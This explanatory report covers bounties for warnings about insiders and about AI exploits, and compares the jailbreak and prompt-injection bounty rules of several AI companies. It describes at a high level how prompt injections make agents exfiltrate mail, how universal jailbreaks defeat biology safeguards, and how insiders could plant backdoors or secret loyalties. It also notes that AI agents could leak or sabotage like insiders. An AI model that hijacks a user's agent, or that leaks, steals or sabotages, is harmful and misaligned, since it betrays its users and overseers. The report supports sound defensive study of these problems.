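# Bounties for early warnings of insider threats and new AI exploit techniques

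## What early-warning bounties pay for

An early-warning bounty is a reward that an organisation offers for information about a harm before it happens, or while there is still time to limit it. Companies and governments have offered these bounties for warnings of two kinds of danger. One is the insider threat, the risk that someone with legitimate access to an organisation, such as an employee or contractor, will misuse that access. The other is a new method of attacking a computer system, a category that now includes ways to bypass an AI model's safeguards.

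In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas customer-support agents to hand over customer records, then demanded $20 million for their silence. Roberts (2025) reported in *Coinbase puts $20 million bounty on crooks who tried to extort firm* that the company refused and offered the same sum for information leading to the criminals' arrest and conviction. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026), the company behind ChatGPT, turned a time-limited bounty into a standing private offer of $50,000 for a "universal jailbreak", which here means a single method that defeats the biology safeguards on its leading models.

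In both cases the payer is buying information that it cannot easily get from its own monitoring or testing. According to Coinbase's *Notice of Data Breach*, the company's monitoring had caught the agents, and it had fired them before the ransom demand arrived. But it could not learn from access logs who had paid them. Similarly, OpenAI's staff can attack its models indefinitely without learning what an outsider with a different idea would try.

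Coinbase made its offer after the records had been taken, too late for an early warning. Fortune (2025) put the cost of the breach at $180 million to $400 million, which gives some idea of how much a co-worker's warning might have been worth. The two offers also differ in their payment trigger, the event that entitles a reporter to the reward. OpenAI can rerun a jailbreak soon after receiving it, while Coinbase's reward requires a conviction, which may take years and depends on police and courts that Coinbase does not control.

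### Colleagues, employers and techniques

A tip is information about what a person or organisation is doing, rather than about a flaw in a system. Coworkers are usually the first to know when an employee is stealing, sabotaging or taking bribes. Others know because someone tried to recruit them too. *Criminal recruiters want people on your payroll* (Pogorelec, 2026) described a market in employee access that is used for fraud, account takeovers and the manipulation of shipments. Every employee who turns down such a recruiter is a potential witness. The employer has the clearest reason to pay for these tips because it is the victim. Third parties sometimes pay as well. *Cybercrime bounty program targets global threat actors* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) covered a bounty from the security company Fortinet and Crime Stoppers International for tips about cybercriminals.

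A colleague named in a false tip of this sort may lose a job or face the police over a misunderstanding. In a case from October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. The Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) alleges that company staff found the device about two days after it was installed. It also alleges that camera footage showed the engineer near the room on several earlier dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there. A co-worker who wondered about this at the time might have raised the alarm sooner. But nearly everyone who lingers near a meeting room is innocent, so a large reward for such suspicions would bring in many false tips.

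A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger caused by the organisation itself. Whistleblowers may have the same access as the co-worker in the previous case, but the employer has little reason to pay for a report that accuses it, so governments pay most of the rewards. Many government schemes offer a percentage award, a share of the fine or of the money recovered because of the tip, and most pay only after the case and any appeals have ended. In October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced a programme for fraud tips that pays $10,000 to $30,000 as soon as a tip leads to criminal charges, and leaves the tipster eligible for a larger award later. The department said that earlier and more certain payment encourages prompt disclosure. A false report can damage the reputations of the organisation and the managers it accuses, and an employer who learns who made it may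 well retaliate.

At the top of a company, a disloyal insider is hard to distinguish from a company that endangers others. *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of tampering with AI models, points out that senior executives can often override security controls, explain away unusual access and influence internal reviews. A chief executive who secretly had the company's model trained to serve his or her own interests would be both an insider threat and the source of the company's wrongdoing. A reward fund run by the company would be of little use against such a person, who could probably control it.

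Techniques that defeat an AI system are often known first to a different group of people, including security researchers, hobbyists, attackers and readers of the forums where attackers compare notes. The system's developer is the natural payer for these reports. If a report is false, nobody is wrongly accused, but it wastes the time of the staff who triage reports by deciding which are real, new and serious. Some people also report in bad faith. Coinbase's Philip Martin told Fortune (2017) that the company kept getting emails from people who claimed to have found a flaw and would reveal it only for a few bitcoin. Coinbase treated these as attempted extortion and ignored them. The main difference with a published bounty is that the payer sets the price and rules beforehand.

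Some people report techniques they did not invent. Anthropic says in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* that it also accepts reports of certain universal jailbreaks that people have come across on social media or public forums. These reports have a technical subject, but the reporter contributes much as a tipster does, by noticing what someone else is doing and telling the party who needs to know.

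### Flaws, techniques and jailbreaks

A vulnerability is a single flaw in a system that an attacker could use. An exploit technique is a general method of attack that works against many flaws, systems or safeguards. For example, an online shop's order form might accept negative numbers, so that a customer who orders minus two mugs receives a credit instead of a bill. The vulnerability is the missing check, which a programmer can add in a few minutes. The technique is to enter values that the form's programmer never thought of. Whoever first had that idea could try it on every shop on the internet, and fixing one shop's form would not protect the others.

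A warning about the technique is therefore worth more than a warning about the mugs, but it is hard to price because one shop pays for it and other shops would benefit too.

A similar distinction applies to AI jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model give output its safeguards are meant to block. Many jailbreaks depend on the wording of one question. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests; Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* defines it as a "generalized technique" that reliably produces forbidden answers whatever the prompt. To test for this, Anthropic gives the researchers it admits a fixed set of harmful biological questions and grades how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. It handles reports of ordinary software flaws, such as badly configured servers, through a separate channel.

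A universal jailbreak resembles the technique in the shop example, and a narrow one resembles the single faulty form. But developers can't repair a trained model by adding the missing line. They have to retrain it or put filters around it, which may also block legitimate requests.

In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, to make the system act against its user. For example, a person might ask an assistant to summarise a web page on which a stranger has planted text telling the assistant to do something else. A user who jailbreaks a system knows at once that the attack has worked, but the victim of a prompt injection may never notice, so a developer cannot count on the people harmed to report it.

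### What an insider could do at an AI company

The most valuable thing to copy is a model's weights, the numbers that it learns in training and that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has the weights has the model, and RAND, the American research organisation, warns that a thief could abuse these "crown jewels" of an AI company almost without restriction. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), no theft of weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025, but a company might not notice a theft or might not announce it.

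The insider thefts on record concern designs and know-how. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) cites a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets, including hardware designs, for the benefit of China. Research know-how is especially hard to guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), identifies 44 routes by which it could leak. Experts consulted for the report rated spying through people as highly feasible for attackers at all five levels of capability in the study. A research idea can be short enough to pass on in conversation or to read off a screen. The recorder at OpenAI is consistent with this, since anyone listening would have been after what people said in the room. The company told the Associated Press that it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken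 weights, source code or customer data (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*).

Theft of this sort leaves few traces in computer logs, which strengthens the case for paying human witnesses. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also count employees who accidentally reveal information, in casual conversation or at conferences, among the major risks. The US government's definition of insider risk also covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly". Anyone designing a reward fund has to decide whether to pay for reports of carelessness, which would give colleagues a reason to report one another's casual conversations.

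An insider could also alter what a model learns. *AI Integrity* distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A subverted model might have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on a certain trigger, or a secret loyalty, a constant tendency to advance someone's interests without any trigger. Outsiders can plant bad data on the public internet and hope that a company collects it. But the data for the later stages of training comes mostly from private sources, so poisoning that data generally requires inside access. An insider can also study the company's filters and craft material that passes them. *AI Integrity* rates insiders as moderately likely to attempt such an attack and hostile states as more likely, though the two overlap when an intelligence service recruits an employee.

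There is little public evidence of actual tampering. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) cites a news report of an intern who allegedly sabotaged model training by changing code, but notes that little information is available. Testing the finished model may not reveal the damage. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes an experiment in which auditors with only outside access could not tell secretly loyal models from ordinary ones. A colleague who saw the data go in might be better able to detect the tampering.

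An employee can also sell access without copying or changing anything, as the bribed support agents at Coinbase did with their access to customer records. At an AI company, the buyer might want to use an unreleased model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists misuse of such internal models by employees and contractors among the threats that developers should assess.

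An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own using a company's files and tools, can also be an insider. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents with privileged access could leak, steal or sabotage much as a human employee could, and that existing insider-risk programmes mostly do not cover them.

### From software bounties to AI bounties

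The idea of paying outsiders for warnings about AI comes from software security. A bug bounty is an organisation's standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws in its systems. Before bounties spread, security researchers already customarily told a product's maker about a flaw before publishing it, so that the maker could prepare a fix. That custom depends on goodwill and reputation, and bounties added cash. Economists have since studied how many more reports a higher reward brings. They express this as an elasticity, which is the percentage change in reports received divided by the percentage change in reward. They have also studied crowding out, in which offering money for an act weakens the moral motive to do it.

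In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) asked whether bounties should extend to AI. Their report grew out of a 2017 workshop in Oxford, and its passage on bounties is a short list of questions in an appendix. They asked whether existing bounties could cover AI, whether to expect or encourage AI companies to pay for exploits specific to AI, and whether a government, charity or philanthropist could pay where the developer would not or could not, as with free software that no single company owns. In a neighbouring passage, they asked whether people should presume AI systems vulnerable until someone proves them secure, which might make private warnings about each new flaw unnecessary, and what the equivalent of a software patch would be. Two of the co-authors, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, were then at OpenAI and later helped to found Anthropic.

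In April 2023, OpenAI opened its first bounty, offering $200 to $20,000 through the platform Bugcrowd for software security flaws in its systems (OpenAI, 2023). The Verge's *OpenAI offers bug bounty for ChatGPT* noted at the time that the bounty paid nothing for jailbreaks.

Anthropic already ran an invitation-only bounty programme for safety problems in its released models. In August 2024, it expanded the programme to let invited researchers attack a safeguard system before the public could use it. *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks. The offer was an early-warning bounty in the full sense, because researchers could report a flaw before the system had any users to harm.

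Not all AI developers offered bounties for jailbreaks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) compared seven AI companies in July 2025. Google's programme accepted some attacks on models, including model theft and the extraction of training data, but excluded jailbreaks. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had no bounty for model vulnerabilities.

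## How AI companies' exploit bounties are written

Several AI companies have changed their bounties since the July 2025 comparison. Google opened a dedicated AI bounty in October 2025, OpenAI added one for safety problems in March 2026, and both OpenAI and Anthropic now run standing private programmes for universal jailbreaks. The published rules show what each company has promised to pay for and on what terms, but not how often it pays.

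OpenAI has three programmes: the Safety Bug Bounty, announced in March (OpenAI, 2026); the Bio Bounty, which buys biology jailbreaks; and an older security bounty, which covers software flaws. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the security bounty's latest rates. The amounts for Google come from SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* and TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. 0DIN, which the browser maker Mozilla backs, buys exploits that work on other companies' models and lists its prices in *AI Bug Bounty*. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares these organisations' reporting forms, and the entries below on public disclosure draw on it.

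| Programme | What counts | What is excluded | Who may take part | Proof required | Secrecy | Top reward (date of figure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks that defeat its biology filters | Narrow jailbreaks; software flaws | Accepted applicants | Detailed, accurate answers to a fixed set of questions | Non-disclosure agreement | $35,000 (May 2026) |
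| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked or harmful agents; leaks of company secrets; evasion of account controls | Jailbreaks; harmless content-policy bypasses | The public | For hijacked agents, success at least 50% of the time | Accepted reports stay unpublished | $7,500 (March 2026) |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety challenge | Models outside the current scope | Accepted applicants | Success on the challenge; partial wins may earn less | Non-disclosure agreement | $50,000 (July 2026) |
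| OpenAI, security | Software flaws in ChatGPT, Codex and other products | Faults in what a model says | Independent researchers | Evidence of the flaw; better reports earn more | Public disclosure possible | $172,000 with bonuses (November 2026) |
| Google, AI | Attacks on users' accounts or data; model theft | Jailbreaks; forbidden content; hallucinations | The public | Clear security or abuse impact | Public disclosure possible | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses (October 2025) |
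| 0DIN | Exploits of any developer's model | Reports its reviewers cannot validate | Outside researchers | A reproducible exploit | Payment comes before publication | $15,000 (December 2026) |

The companies differ most over jailbreaks. 0DIN buys them openly, Anthropic and OpenAI pay for them in private programmes, and Google still does not pay. The reasons Google gives in its policies are that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing every jailbreak may be impossible (collected in Piao, Woods and Li, 2025, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*).

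Press accounts of Google's rules seem to disagree about prompt injections. SecurityWeek listed them as excluded, while TechRadar listed them as covered. Google probably decides whether to pay based on what the injection does. Planted text that makes a model say something odd earns nothing, but planted text that makes the model alter a victim's account falls into Google's most serious category.

Anthropic also has a public bounty for flaws in its infrastructure and code, but lists "compromises involving an insider" among the findings it does not normally reward. A researcher who discovered that an employee was selling access could still tell the company, but could not count on being paid.

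### One report at OpenAI

The first item on OpenAI's list of what its Safety Bug Bounty covers is third-party prompt injection with data exfiltration. For example, a researcher might hide a line of text on a test web page, ask OpenAI's browsing agent to summarise the page, and watch the agent send the contents of her test mailbox to another address.

The researcher then has to show that the attack works at least 50% of the time. OpenAI's announcement does not give a number of attempts, which matters for borderline cases. An attack with a true success rate of 40% would pass a twenty-attempt test about a quarter of the time. An attack that works once in ten tries would almost never pass, yet if a thousand agents read a page containing it, about a hundred would leak their users' mail. A high threshold helps engineers, who need to see a fault recur before they can tell whether they have fixed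 it, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous an attack is.

The detailed rules seem more flexible. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a passage in which OpenAI accepts high-impact "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the researcher can show that the result was not a fluke. An attack that rarely works but does great damage might still qualify.

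OpenAI's safety and security teams triage the reports together and can move them between the two programmes. If a reported problem turned out to be caused by an ordinary permissions error that let anyone read other people's data, the report would belong to the security bounty. If the report stayed with the safety team, it could earn up to $7,500, according to Quinn, who covered the launch. The forum post gives the minimum reward as $250.

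OpenAI's bounty excludes content-policy bypasses that have no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse, such as getting ChatGPT to use rude language or to explain something that any search engine would turn up. OpenAI sends people looking for jailbreaks to its private campaigns. It may pay for flaws outside its listed categories case by case, if there is a direct path to user harm and a set of "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Many jailbreaks would fail the second condition because they have no simple patch, so the condition gives people the least reason to report dangers that nobody yet knows how to fix.

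OpenAI asks applicants to its Bio Bounty for their name, affiliation and experience, and those it accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. The version for the model GPT-5.5 had five biology questions, according to the forum post, and a jailbreak had to get past the safeguards on all of them. In July 2026 OpenAI raised the reward from $25,000 to $50,000 and extended the programme to GPT-5.6 and later models. OpenAI may also pay smaller sums for partial wins. This gives a researcher whose jailbreak works on three questions a reason to report it now instead of waiting until it works on all five, although OpenAI promises no particular amount.

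OpenAI's security bounty pays the most. Critical flaws in core products have a base reward of up to $30,000, and exceptional ones up to $100,000. Pogorelec reported that bonuses for report quality and for a researcher's record with the company can bring the total to $172,000. That is about 23 times the safety programme's maximum, even though a hijacked agent might expose the same mailbox as a conventional flaw. One reason for the gap may be that a software flaw can often expose every customer at once. Another is that the company can act on a report of a software flaw more easily. OpenAI said in an earlier policy, quoted by Piao and colleagues, that model security problems suited bounties poorly because "they are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

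OpenAI raised these rates in November 2026 and applied the increase to reports still awaiting a reward. It also promised to pay the difference on bounties from the previous 30 days. Researchers who expect rates to rise have a reason to delay reporting a finding, and back-payment weakens that reason.

### Novel, universal and severe

Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each "novel, universal jailbreak", and it decides what is novel. Under its more detailed public security rules, if two people report the same flaw, Anthropic pays only for the first report that it can fully reproduce. If several flaws have one underlying cause, it pays once. This single payment removes the incentive to split one discovery into several reports, but it also means that someone who explains a general technique may earn no more than someone who happens to find one instance of it.

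A researcher cannot tell in advance whether a finding is new, because only the company can see what it has already received or plans to fix. In May 2026 Anthropic was rebuilding the step at which Claude Code, its programming agent, asks for permission to run a command. It warned that it would probably close reports of bypasses of that step as duplicates if the rebuild would fix them, so a researcher could be the first to report a real vulnerability and still earn nothing.

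In practice, Anthropic and OpenAI count a jailbreak as "universal" if it passes the company's own biology test. Anthropic also uses its grade for the answers to set the payment. A method that unlocked every forbidden subject except biology would fail both companies' tests, even though it would be universal in the ordinary sense.

The companies do not agree on what is severe. Google ranks flaws by category and by product, so that the same flaw is worth more in Search than in a minor service. 0DIN has four tiers:

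- Low, $500: a single prompt that produces unsafe output or gets around a refusal.
- Medium, $2,500: attacks over several turns of conversation, extraction of the developer's hidden instructions, or exploits that work on models from different companies.
- High, $5,000: theft of training data or other sensitive material, misuse of a model's tools, or a chain of prompt injections with real consequences.
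- Severe, $15,000: running the attacker's own code on the system, stealing data across customers' accounts, or combining jailbreaks into a chain that an attacker could use at once.

0DIN's second tier covers techniques that defeat several developers' models. Warnings of this kind could protect the most people, but 0DIN pays a sixth of its top reward for them. The same tier covers extracting a model's hidden instructions, which Anthropic does not regard as a security risk and publishes itself.

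### Anthropic's severity scale

A dispute in June 2026 showed that judgments about a jailbreak's severity can have large consequences. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), Amazon researchers had found a way to make Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also produced code demonstrating an attack. The US government learned of the report and on June 12 applied export controls to Fable 5 and its less restricted sibling, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had trained a new filter and found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities.

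Anthropic then published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, on which it is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, has five levels, and Anthropic intends each to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak gets a score on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
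- **Breadth** is how many distinct targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

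Jailbreaks with no capability gain are rated CJS-0 ("None" or "Informational") and are not scored further. For the rest, the sum of the four scores determines whether the jailbreak is CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) or CJS-4 (Critical). In a separate account of jailbreak types, Anthropic describes narrow jailbreaks that unlock one harmful behaviour as typically of low to moderate severity. This would correspond roughly to CJS-1 and CJS-2. Anthropic is most concerned about universal jailbreaks. Its example from the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. In such a case, Anthropic says it would start deploying countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed the severity.

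Reviewers can raise the level set by the sum but cannot lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if no repair was possible soon, or if the jailbreak became much worse when combined with another open finding.

Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have scored as serious. A jailbroken model that finds it today scores CJS-0, because every scanner already detects it. Comparing a model with existing tools is a sensible way to measure added risk, but Anthropic also used this argument in its own defence in June. The Amazon finding would score at or near the bottom by this measure. Anthropic had a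 stake in how the scale sets its baseline, so it matters whether partners and governments adopt the scale without changing that method.

If a company tied rewards to the CJS level, the discoverability score would give researchers an incentive to leak jailbreaks, because a jailbreak would score higher if leaked than if kept secret. In its posts, Anthropic proposes the scale for setting priorities and talking to governments, and does not connect it to payment.

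Along with the framework, Anthropic opened a channel on HackerOne, a platform that hosts bounties, for researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. Neither of its two posts about the channel mentions a reward. The company also said it was creating a team to monitor its main jailbreak channels around the clock. For early warnings, this monitoring may matter as much as a reward, because a report sent on a Friday night could otherwise go unread until Monday.

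### What the rest of the industry accepts

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are unusual in writing so much about AI flaws. Piao and colleagues took 264 companies from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, and found 168 disclosure documents by searching bounty platforms, company websites and the standard files where websites list security contacts. Only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws, and the researchers sorted the passages that did by theme. Two of them independently coded the same 100 passages and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). They also used archived pages to trace changes in the policies up to August 2025.

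About 40% of the companies offered cash bounties, and another 16% had a formal policy for receiving reports but paid nothing. The researchers could find no reporting channel at about 36% of the companies. Only 8% of companies that build their own large models lacked one.

The policies that mentioned AI were most likely to cover flaws that resemble conventional ones. All nine mentions of unauthorised access to data put it in scope, as did nine of ten mentions of model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model. Prompt injection was in scope in ten mentions and out of scope in four, while jailbreaks were in scope in three and out of scope in eight. These numbers are small and cover only the minority of companies that mentioned AI. The most common reasons for excluding a problem were that it had no demonstrable impact or that the model was behaving as expected. Five companies cited a lack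 of reproducibility, and two said they could not patch the problem.

Only 33 bounties published rewards for AI flaws. Twenty of those paid the same for AI flaws as for other flaws, nine generally paid more and four paid less. No company's top reward for an AI flaw exceeded its top reward for a conventional one. This still holds at OpenAI after the 2026 increases, since the $50,000 reward for a biology jailbreak is well below the maximum reward for an exceptional software flaw.

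Piao and colleagues classed 46 companies as having clarified their position on AI flaws, 115 as silent and 103 as restrictive. Almost all of the restrictive companies had no channel for reports, and only seven refused AI reports outright. Silent companies may still act on reports. The maker of the programming tool Cursor, for example, had patched a prompt injection that let attackers run code, although its policy did not mention AI. The researchers could not examine private programmes, where much of the paid work on jailbreaks takes place. Their data also predates OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, and they then classed OpenAI among the companies that took AI reports through a separate, unpaid channel.

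The study also compared the policies with 320 public incidents involving these companies. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of companies accepted reports of such problems. The incident database relies heavily on news coverage, which favours visible harms over quiet intrusions, so the true gap may be smaller. A bounty may also be unsuitable for a problem like misinformation, where thousands of people could each submit a valid example and the company would learn little after the first thousand.

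### One form for many developers

Many jailbreaks work on several companies' models, but each company's programme covers only its own. Researchers in Anthropic's private programme may not disclose a jailbreak outside it without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it, so they would need Anthropic's consent to warn a competitor whose model was vulnerable to the same method. But Anthropic says researchers in its public security bounty are free to report similar flaws to other organisations.

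Longpre and colleagues studied this problem by comparing 12 reporting systems and consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They found that many AI researchers did not know where to report flaws, and that the organisations disagreed about what was in scope. The reporting forms ranged from 7 fields for OpenAI's security bounty to 53 for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. They found little sign that developers passed reports to competitors whose models might share the flaw. Few of the systems offered guidance on material such as child sexual abuse images, which can be illegal to possess even as evidence.

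FLARE-AI is a proposed open-source form that a reporter can send to many recipients at once. It opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the reporter answers yes to the last question, the normal process ends and the form directs them to the proper authorities. Otherwise it shows only the relevant fields, up to 30, of which six are compulsory. The reporter can then download the finished report or send it to their choice of dozens of developers, security agencies and incident databases. Recipients' software can read the report automatically. FLARE-AI does not store reports by default, which limits what a thief could steal, but its designers acknowledge that sending reports of unfixed flaws to many recipients is also risky.

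Security researchers tested early versions of the form by reporting flaws they had already found, and the designers fixed the parts where the researchers got stuck. Nobody has yet measured whether the form brings in more reports or gets flaws fixed sooner. Researchers also are not paid for using it, so one who hopes for $35,000 from Anthropic would still have to apply there, sign the agreement and keep quiet. The most valuable jailbreaks may therefore be the last to reach a shared system. Developers could change this by allowing participants to warn other affected companies in confidence.

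### Who should be allowed in

The forum post argues that the existing programmes are "too narrow in scope and ambition". When its author looked at OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, the programme had rewarded six reports, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The author objects to the 50% rule, the exclusion of jailbreaks, and private programmes that admit only people with relevant experience. The author also wants companies to publish examples of accepted and rejected reports.

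*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* gives robust systems as the most likely reason that OpenAI had paid only six rewards, but the number is weak evidence of robustness. The post dates the programme to July 2025, but OpenAI announced its public launch in March 2026. The post also gives the biology reward as $25,000, so it was apparently written before the increase in July 2026, when the public programme was less than four months old. The low number might therefore reflect a slow start. It might also mean that few people had tried, that most reports were poor or that OpenAI was rejecting good ones. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without the number of submissions and the reasons for rejection, which is a good argument for publishing both.

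OpenAI's announcement applies the 50% reproducibility figure to prompt injections and data theft, while biology jailbreaks go to a different programme with a different test. The author's complaint that a terrorist group would need a jailbreak to work only once is therefore only partly right. It is stronger for prompt injections, since an attacker can plant the same text in front of many agents and wait for one to follow it.

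Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, raised the opposite worry in a 2023 report. It supported trials of safety bounties and thought them unlikely to cause a catastrophe at the capabilities of the time. But it warned that as models improved, inviting the public to attack them might spread harmful knowledge or produce dangerous outputs, and it compared the risk to that of research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. It recommended reviewing the risk every year and stopping if it became too great. Models are now far more capable, so its view that a catastrophe was unlikely applies less well today than its warning does.

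The case for restricted access is strongest in biology. A successful entry consists of detailed answers to questions about biological weapons, and the questions reveal what the developer considers dangerous. Vetting applicants limits who sees the questions and answers. It also lets a company give testers special access, as Anthropic does with free use of a test version of its model, without giving attackers the same help. Smaller programmes are also easier to triage. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) describes how Google paused its open-source software bounty in October 2026 because of the large number of AI-generated reports.

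Limiting bounties to approved applicants can miss exploits, because attackers don't need approval to look for them. The first person to find a new jailbreak may be a hobbyist with no affiliation to list on an application. Non-disclosure agreements also keep warnings from other developers and the public. Rethink Priorities worried that private bounties would pay people to keep quiet about striking failures they would otherwise have published.

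A company can keep its questions secret and still open its bounty to anyone by accepting methods through an encrypted form, testing them on the questions itself, and paying for those that work. According to the forum post, Anthropic opened a similar public form in May 2025, with one biology question as the test, but did not promise a reward. The post also suggests giving newcomers a confidential test environment and using language models to grade first attempts. These measures would let more people take part without giving them the most dangerous material, but the company would have to run many more tests.

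Rethink Priorities preferred a model in which an independent organisation or a government would define dangerous capabilities and pay members of the public who could draw them out of models already on the market, with prizes of up to $1 million. By default, the organisation or government would publish the submissions it judged safe to release. Rethink Priorities estimated that a well-resourced trial would cost up to $500,000. For programmes that developers run themselves, it suggested either holding public contests, with prizes of up to $10,000, or inviting trusted hunters, with prizes of up to $100,000.

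Having a third party run the bounties would remove a conflict of interest. The company now writes the rules, judges the entries and pays the winners, and it may find it easier to reject an embarrassing result than to reward it. Anthropic, for example, decides what counts as substantial harmful information at its "sole criteria and discretion". The company still decides even when a platform such as HackerOne handles the reports. An independent fund could also reward a technique on behalf of every developer it affects, and cover companies that offer no bounty.

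A bounty run by someone other than the AI developer would need outside funding and might face legal trouble for organising attacks on a system without the developer's agreement. It would also depend on the developer to fix the flaw. 0DIN shows that a buyer outside the big AI companies can attract repeat contributors. Its most prolific contributor had sent in 157 submissions by December 2026. But 0DIN is a business that turns what it buys into security tools and a feed of known attacks for its customers. A public fund modelled on it would have to decide whether to share warnings with developers that refuse to help fund it.

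## Reward funds for tips about insiders

A company can check a jailbreak by running it again, but a tip about a person needs an investigation, and the person may be innocent. Most organisations that pay for such tips therefore wait for criminal charges, a conviction or a fine before paying. This protects them from paying for false accusations, but a co-worker who reports a suspicion takes a risk immediately and may wait years for the money or never receive it.

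### The Coinbase fund

At least some of the support agents who sold Coinbase's customer data worked for TaskUs, a Texas contractor that runs customer support for technology firms. It had staff in Indore, India, who could look up Coinbase customers' accounts. Weiss and Roberts (2025) report in *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* that TaskUs workers in India earned $500 to $700 a month.

The most detailed public account of the theft comes from a class-action lawsuit against TaskUs, which disputes it. Weiss (2025) reported in *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* that the lawsuit alleges one agent in Indore began stealing data in September 2024 and the thieves received $200 for each photograph of an account. She allegedly took as many as 200 photographs on some days. At that rate, three or four photographs would have earned her a month's wages, and 200 would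 have earned her $40,000. The lawsuit also alleges that she and an accomplice recruited other employees until January 2025, and that team leaders and operations managers were complicit.

TaskUs says it found only two employees who stole customer data, but in January 2025 it dismissed 226 people in Indore who worked on the Coinbase account. According to the lawsuit, it dismissed them because it could not identify everyone involved. If that is right, TaskUs needed information that honest employees on the same floor may have had.

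Coinbase dates the thefts from December 2024. Its monitoring had caught the agents, but the company concluded that the incidents were part of a single campaign only after the ransom email arrived on May 11, 2025, according to Security Affairs' *Coinbase disclosed a data breach after an extortion attempt*, which quotes Coinbase's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). By then the criminals had data on more than 69,000 customers, including home addresses, account balances and images of identity documents. They could not use it to withdraw money, but they could telephone customers, pose as Coinbase staff and talk them into transferring their cryptocurrency.

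On May 15 Coinbase refused to pay the $20 million ransom and announced its reward fund. In two sentences, Coinbase's *Protecting Our Customers* offers the money for information leading to the attackers' "arrest and conviction" and gives an email address for tips. It does not say how the company would divide the fund among several informants, whether it would pay anything if only one support agent were convicted, or whether a bribed agent who named the recruiters could collect. Such an agent might be the best witness available, but would have to confess to a crime by email before finding out whether they were eligible.

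In December 2025 Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, announced that police in Hyderabad had arrested a former support agent, writing "Another one down and more still to come" (The Week, 2025). *An arrest has been made in the Coinbase ransomware breach* noted that it was unclear whether the reward fund had played a role. Coinbase has not announced any payment from the fund. In 2025 the company spent $311.2 million in cash on customer reimbursements and direct legal costs from the incident, according to its annual report, reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *Coinbase Global, Inc. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2026). That total includes no reward, but this is weak evidence about the fund, because the Hyderabad arrest came in the last days of the year and Coinbase pays only after a conviction.

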